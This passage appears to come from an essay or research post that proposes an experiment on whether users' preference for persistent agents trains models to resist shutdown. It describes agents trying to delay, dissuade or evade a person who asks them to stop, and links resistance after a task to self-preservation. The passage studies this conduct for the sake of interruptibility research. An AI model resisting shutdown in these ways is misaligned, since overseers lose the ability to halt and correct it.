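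Worse performance could discourage developers from going further. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. The argument applies mainly to designs meant to work whatever goals an agent has. Rewarding an agent for halting on request is a more modest measure, and it would not obviously make the agent worse at selling a car.

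### An experiment with and without persistence

To find out whether user demand causes resistance to shutdown, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the persistence that users are thought to prefer. They would first show users pairs of agents, one that stops at an obstacle to ask and one that keeps going, and record which one the users chose. If users mostly chose the agent that asked, the argument that their demand produces resistance would fail before any training took place.

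If they preferred persistence, the researchers would train three versions of the model on the same tasks for the same length of time:

- The control version gets rewards for good work, with nothing extra for persisting.
- The persistent version also gets rewards that follow the users' choices.
- The interruptible version gets the same rewards as the persistent one, plus a reward for halting when an authorised person asks.

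Volunteers would then use the agents for ordinary work, which would make an agent less likely to mistake a request to stop for a puzzle. They would sometimes make that request during a task or just after it. Some agents would have clear instructions about shutdown, and others would have none. A separate mechanism would halt any agent that ignored the request, and the researchers would record whether it had tried to delay, dissuade or evade the person.

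| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The persistent version resists no more than the control | Users' taste for persistence doesn't cause resistance |
| It resists more, but only without clear instructions | Confusion about which request comes first |
| It resists more even with clear instructions, but only during a task | Task focus |
| It also resists more after finishing | Something closer to self-preservation |

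About 600 stop requests for each version would be enough to detect a rise in resistance from 2% to 5%, if the results were independent. But training the same model twice can produce different behaviour, so the researchers would need to train each version several times. They would also have to check that the versions were equally capable, because a more capable model might simply understand the request better.

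The interruptible version would test whether developers could satisfy the same customers without the risk of resistance to shutdown. If it stopped as reliably as the control and users liked it as much as the persistent version, a company could train models to persist at tasks and still accept shutdown without losing sales.
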